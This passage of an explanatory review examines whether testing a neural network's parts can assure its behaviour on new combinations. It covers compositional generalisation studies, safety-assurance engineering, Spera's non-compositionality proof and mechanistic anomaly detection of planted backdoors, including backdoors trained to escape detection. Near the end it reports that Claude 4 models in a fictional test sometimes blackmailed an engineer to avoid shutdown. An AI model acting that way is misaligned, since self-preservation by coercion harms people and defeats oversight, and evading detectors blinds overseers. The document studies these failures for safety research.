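Swaps become much less useful if part of the input affects the answer in more than one way. Suppose the task is still to add the first two numbers and multiply by the third, but then to add the second number again. Now (2, 5, 10) gives 75 and (3, 4, 10) gives 74. The intermediate sum is 7 both times, but "2, 5" and "3, 4" are no longer interchangeable, because the second number also affects the final step.

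In Chang and colleagues' version of this task, only fragments with the same second symbol can replace one another. The network failed to master the task in ordinary training, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations of familiar steps. After extremely long training it reached 96%, but it still represented the same intermediate result differently depending on the second symbol.

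This undermines the stability premise. A tester would call 7 the same intermediate result in both cases, but the network passes it on in different forms, so success with one form is weak evidence that the network will succeed with the other. Training the network to write out the intermediate result reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Chang and colleagues do not claim that all networks are limited to pattern matching. A network can also generalise by relying on a property of an operation, such as the fact that order makes no difference in addition, or by reusing one operation, as the looped network did when it used the same weights for both lookups. A tester can therefore apply their limit only with reason to believe that the network has no better method.

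### New sequences that compute old functions

"Add 100, then double" and "double, then add 200" are different sequences of steps that compute the same function. A model that has learnt one from input-output examples may pass a test of the other without combining anything. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can account for most of a model's apparent success.

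Researchers trained small transformers on sequences of operations on strings of letters, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Some models gave only the final answer, while others also learnt to write the intermediate results. The models that answered directly seemed to handle new sequences when training had included others with the same overall effect. When the researchers removed this overlap, their accuracy fell to nearly zero, so the earlier success was not evidence for the mechanism premise.

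Both kinds of model also did worse when the operations appeared in positions, or next to neighbours, that were rarer in training. Pruthi and colleagues recommend counting a test combination as new only if its overall function is new. They also found that equivalent functions matter outside toy tasks. An eight-billion-weight Llama model became significantly better at predicting the output of programs in an existing coding benchmark when they expanded its training data to include sequences with equivalent effects.

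### How much variety is enough

If each task has T steps, with D possible operations at each step, there are D^T possible tasks. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model could learn all of them by training on about D of them. With ten operations and five steps, that would mean learning 100,000 tasks from about ten.

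Experiments with robots suggest that training on a well-chosen fraction of the tasks can be enough. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), researchers selected 16 of 64 tasks that together contained every pair of instruction elements. A robot policy trained on these 16 succeeded at 78.2% of the unseen tasks, while one trained on all 64 succeeded at 78.6% overall. Small training sets that contained every element, but not every pair, gave poor results. This agrees with the grid puzzles, where networks usually needed to see changes in pairs before they could combine three.

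Variety seems to matter more than quantity for images as well. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports better results on unseen combinations when the same number of training images covered more values of each property. Training on more of the possible combinations also helped. Moisio and colleagues likewise kept their training sets about the same size when they added variety to COGS, so their gains did not come from more data.

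Whether the pairs themselves matter is less clear. Henry (2026) trained a 60-million-weight language model on COGS and at first found that choosing examples to cover more pairs raised accuracy on the easier test cases by 26.24 percentage points. But those training sets also contained more distinct examples, which accounted for a gain of 30.20 points. Choosing less typical examples lowered accuracy by 4.33 points, and covering more pairs raised it by only 0.37. This is a self-published result for one small model, but it shows how easily researchers can mistake the effect of more distinct examples for the effect of more pairs. None of these experiments gives a threshold that would guarantee success on a new task.

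### A certificate from the parts alone

In *When Does Composition Compose?*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Shastry derive a "safety radius" from data on the parts alone, which is much closer to what a tester wants. In machine learning, a certified radius is usually the distance from known cases within which a guarantee holds.

Data on the parts cannot guarantee that a new combination will be correct without a further assumption. For example, two networks could each add 100 perfectly and double numbers perfectly, but one could do the steps in the wrong order when asked to do both. Their results on the separate tasks would be identical, and their activations might be too, so any guarantee calculated from these data alone would be the same for both networks.

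In Karuturi and colleagues' framework, the missing information comes from what they call compositional faithfulness, which measures how accurately the operation a network uses to combine its internal representations mirrors the true structure of the task. The correct and incorrect networks would differ in faithfulness, so a certificate that depends on it could in principle tell them apart. But faithfulness would have to hold for the untested combinations too, which is a more precise version of the combination premise.

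The researchers tested their framework on SCAN, COGS, CFQ and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require more than one fact. They also used the framework to audit two open language models with seven and eight billion weights. SCAN, COGS and CFQ are favourable cases because their designers specified the correct structure. To check the assumption on a deployed model, a tester would need a similar specification of the real task and access to the model's activations. Outside testers of a commercial model usually have neither. The company that built the model has the activations, but nobody has written down the correct structure for most of what people ask the model to do.

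Related work proposes other internal measures. *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models* measures how far a network's representations depart from the way expressions combine, for instance whether "twice" changes the representation of "jump" in the same way as that of "run". This measure strongly predicted success on new combinations in small transformers. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, measure how consistently a network's internal representations respond when one part of the input changes. Across four transformer designs on SCAN and COGS, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on new combinations.

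They also prove that the extra error on new combinations is at most proportional to 1 minus the index, apart from statistical terms. An index of 0.95 would limit the extra error to 5 percentage points if the constant of proportionality were 1, but to 50 if it were 10. A tester who doesn't know the constant can use the index to compare networks, but not to certify that a network is reliable on new combinations.

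Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *The Spurious Composition Problem*, prove that a network can combine parts without losing accuracy only if its representation of each part carries no information about the parts that usually accompany it. They also prove that standard training violates this condition on any realistic data, which is a reason to expect ordinary networks to lose accuracy on new combinations. If "hedgehog" is nearly always a subject in training, for example, its representation will tend to carry information about being a subject. On their benchmarks, training that penalised this extra information raised accuracy by 30 to 46 percentage points over the best alternative. A developer could add this penalty when training a new model, but a tester who receives a finished one can only measure how much of this information its representations carry.

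## Relying on tested parts in safety assurance

Engineers regularly certify aircraft whose parts they tested separately, but nobody can yet calculate a guarantee for a deployed language model from data on its parts. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains what justifies certifying aircraft this way. It defines assurance as giving good reasons to believe that harmful failures will stay below a stated rate, such as one in a million uses. For critical systems, test results are only a small part of those reasons.

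### What engineers know besides the test results

Engineers begin by analysing hazards, asking, for example, what would happen if a signal arrived late, had the wrong value or did not arrive. They use these hazards to derive requirements, which state what the system must do and what it can assume about its surroundings. They then write a specification for each component and design an architecture that limits how far a fault in one component can spread. Finally, they check that the specifications meet the requirements, that the finished system meets the specifications, and that anything extra, such as the unused parts of a software library included for a few trigonometric functions, is harmless.

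This work supports all five premises of the argument from tested parts. The specifications show how the task divides into the components' tasks, and checking the finished system against them shows that it uses those components. The architecture keeps each component stable by limiting what can affect it. The hazard analysis covers how components interact, and the assumptions about the surroundings show which inputs the tests need to cover.

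Interactions need their own analysis because a system can fail even when every component meets its specification. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded. It gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so software that had worked on Ariane 4 received a number too large for it to store. The doubling function had the same problem when it received 1022 after passing tests up to 999.

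### Why testing alone is not enough

Catastrophic failures in airliners must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. Testers would therefore need about a billion failure-free hours, or 115,000 years, to show that a system is safe enough. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

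The 50% follows from a simple model in which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing. The chance that n successes in a row will be followed by m more is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 successes, the chance of another 1,000 is about 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%.

Knowledge of the design changes this calculation. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. They also don't need to justify the system's whole working life before its first flight. If the fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to begin with, and failure-free flying in that year then helps to justify the next.

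Bloomfield and Rushby hold that learned components cannot currently provide this prior confidence, because they learn their behaviour from examples and their inner workings are opaque. Researchers still have no agreed list of parts to inspect. Tests alone could establish a much weaker claim, such as one failure in a thousand uses, but only if the tests are a random sample of real use, and testers have no such sample for a combination that nobody has tried.

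Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarding a neural network with simpler components that can catch its mistakes. For example, if a network is given 922 and has to add 100 and then double the result, a short program can check its answer of 2044 by halving it and subtracting 100, which should give 922. Engineers can assure that program in the usual way and don't have to trust the network, as long as the system can safely reject a wrong answer.

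This is harder when the guard has to recognise a pedestrian, because it then needs a learned component of its own. If a car's driving network and its guard each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their failures are independent, they will both miss only one in a million. If they always miss the same people, the guard adds nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend using different kinds of component.

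### Two safe systems that are unsafe together

Even knowing everything about each component would not show that a combination is safe. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this in a model where each system has capabilities and rules determine which capabilities combine to produce new ones. A system is safe if applying the rules to its capabilities never produces a forbidden result.

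The counterexample needs only two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, and one rule: u₁ and u₂ together produce the forbidden result f.

| Capabilities | What the rule adds | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | Nothing | Yes |
| u₂ | Nothing | Yes |
| u₁ and u₂ | f | No |

Suppose one software agent can read a company's confidential files but can't send messages outside the company, while another can send messages but can't read the files. Neither can leak a file on its own, but together they can. Both agents may work perfectly, so measuring their error rates more precisely would not reveal the danger.

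Testing every pair of systems is not enough either. If a forbidden result needs three capabilities and each of three systems has a different one, every pair is safe but all three together are not. The problem disappears only if every rule needs just one capability, because then any result the combined system can reach is one that a member could already reach alone.

The theorem proves that any check done on each system separately will sometimes approve an unsafe combination, unless it also rejects systems that are safe on their own. Spera adds that better component design cannot fix this. But developers can check the combination, and in Spera's model this is quick if they know all the rules. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), also by Spera, shows that they can update the check when a system changes, without starting again. The main difficulty with neural networks is that nobody has a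 complete list of their capabilities or of the rules for combining them.

In the model, any part of a safe system is also safe, because removing a capability never makes a new result possible. But a real system may have a component that blocks messages containing confidential files, and removing that component makes the system less safe.

The theorem also doesn't show how often combining safe systems produces an unsafe one. Spera examined 900 records of tasks that required several software tools and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Most such steps may well be harmless. In Spera's own example of a trip to Paris, an agent can issue an itinerary only after booking both a flight and a hotel. The 42.6% therefore measures how common joint requirements are, whether or not they are dangerous. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers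 already knew the underlying mathematics. The paper's contribution is to apply it to AI agents.

### Checking the mechanism while the model is in use

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to check the mechanism premise each time a model produces an output. Developers first collect examples on which they believe the model works normally. A detector then estimates whether a new output came from the same internal processes, without needing a full account of them.

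One simple detector measures how far the model's activations are from their usual values. If a neuron averages 5 on trusted examples with a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 11 is three standard deviations away and might justify a closer look. Real detectors do this for many neurons and account for how they vary together.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many anomaly detectors on two models, one with seven billion weights and the other with eight billion. They had trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a person from one group, and to use a faulty shortcut when it mentioned someone from another. The trusted examples were easy questions with names from the first group. The test questions were harder and used new names from both groups.

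The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. One detector averaged 0.79 on Llama 3.1. It did about as well when the shortcut gave the right answer (0.81) as when it did not (0.77), so it was not just detecting wrong answers. A check on the mechanism premise needs to detect shortcuts even when the answer is right. But no detector worked well across all models and tasks, and many scores on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks were close to chance.

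The original tasks used a single name for each group. When Johnston and colleagues introduced more names, detection improved on only one task and became much worse on several, which suggests that some of the detectors' earlier success came from recognising the name instead of the method.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a method based on influence functions instead of comparing activations. The method makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects performance on the trusted examples and on the new input. If changes that make the model worse at adding 100 to 5 also make it worse at adding 100 to 922, the two answers probably depend on the same weights. A low correlation between the effects on the trusted examples and on the new input suggests that the new answer depends on different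 weights.

The tests mainly covered backdoors, which are behaviours someone has planted in a model to appear only in response to a particular cue. The table gives AUROC scores for language models.

| Planted behaviour | Best of four activation-based detectors | Influence method |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cue, after the longest training | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Cue that the model has to infer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
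| Behaviour trained to escape detection | 0.91 | 1.00 |

On image models, they used a score that rises when a defence stops the planted behaviour and falls when accuracy on normal images drops. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Their method averaged 0.93 and the next best 0.83. They set the alarm threshold at the value that gave the highest score, so a developer who has to choose it in advance should expect somewhat worse results. When the planted behaviour had made up only 0.1% of the training data, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

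These are strong results for planted behaviours, but a mistake in combining ordinary skills may be much harder to detect. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a planted behaviour must rely on weight changes that hardly affect normal outputs, or it would damage the model's ordinary performance. A network that wrongly doubles 922 before adding 100 may be using its ordinary doubler and adder. Its answer of 1944 could then correlate well with the trusted examples, because the mechanism premise is true even though the combination premise is false. A correct new combination might also raise an alarm just because no trusted example used those skills together.

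The method also requires more computation than a simple check of activations, and developers need examples whose mechanisms they already trust, not just examples with correct answers. False alarms are also a problem if abnormal outputs are rare. Suppose one output in a thousand is abnormal, and a detector catches 95% of those but flags 5% of normal outputs. Among 100,000 outputs, it will flag 95 abnormal ones and 4,995 normal ones.

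### Whether a disposition can be a tested part

Developers would also like to rely on a model's dispositions, such as honesty, in situations they have not tested. This resembles the argument from tested parts if a disposition is a part that the model brings to each new situation. Relying on dispositions can fail. In a fictional test, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, although they had been through safety training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the main reason was that nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with software tools.

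In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a different name. If good behaviour depends on the name, it does not satisfy the stability premise.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. This lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on examples similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations.

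Another kind of training generalised much further. It used conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The AI faced no dilemma itself and had no tools, but this training reduced misbehaviour in the tests just as much, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. This model also did better in the separate audit. In another experiment, training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act) reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

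These results are good evidence that a disposition can extend to very different situations, though weaker evidence about the mechanism. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers, but they have not found a part of the network that does this reasoning in both settings.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a less successful attempt. Researchers trained one version of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing to behave well, another on documents about AIs choosing to behave badly, and a third on neither. The versions differed as expected on questions similar to the documents. In conversations, the first two usually behaved about equally well. In tasks where the model acted on its own, all three had similar average scores. The documents and the later training differed from Anthropic's, so the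 two results don't contradict each other. The OpenAI researchers also warn that such documents may make a model better at recognising tests without making it behave better elsewhere.

Training can produce a broad disposition or a narrow habit, and both can get the same score on a test that resembles the training. Looking inside the model might help distinguish them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' inner workings to predict how training will affect their alignment with what people want. Lindsey's team now focuses less on breaking models down completely into understandable components and more on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. For now, developers have to test the model in situations unlike those it trained on and keep those situations out of later training.

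Such tests still cannot rule out rare failures. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's tests of this kind, but Kutasov and colleagues say this does not guarantee its safety in every situation. A model that misbehaved once in a thousand cases would have a 37% chance of passing all of a thousand independent trials.
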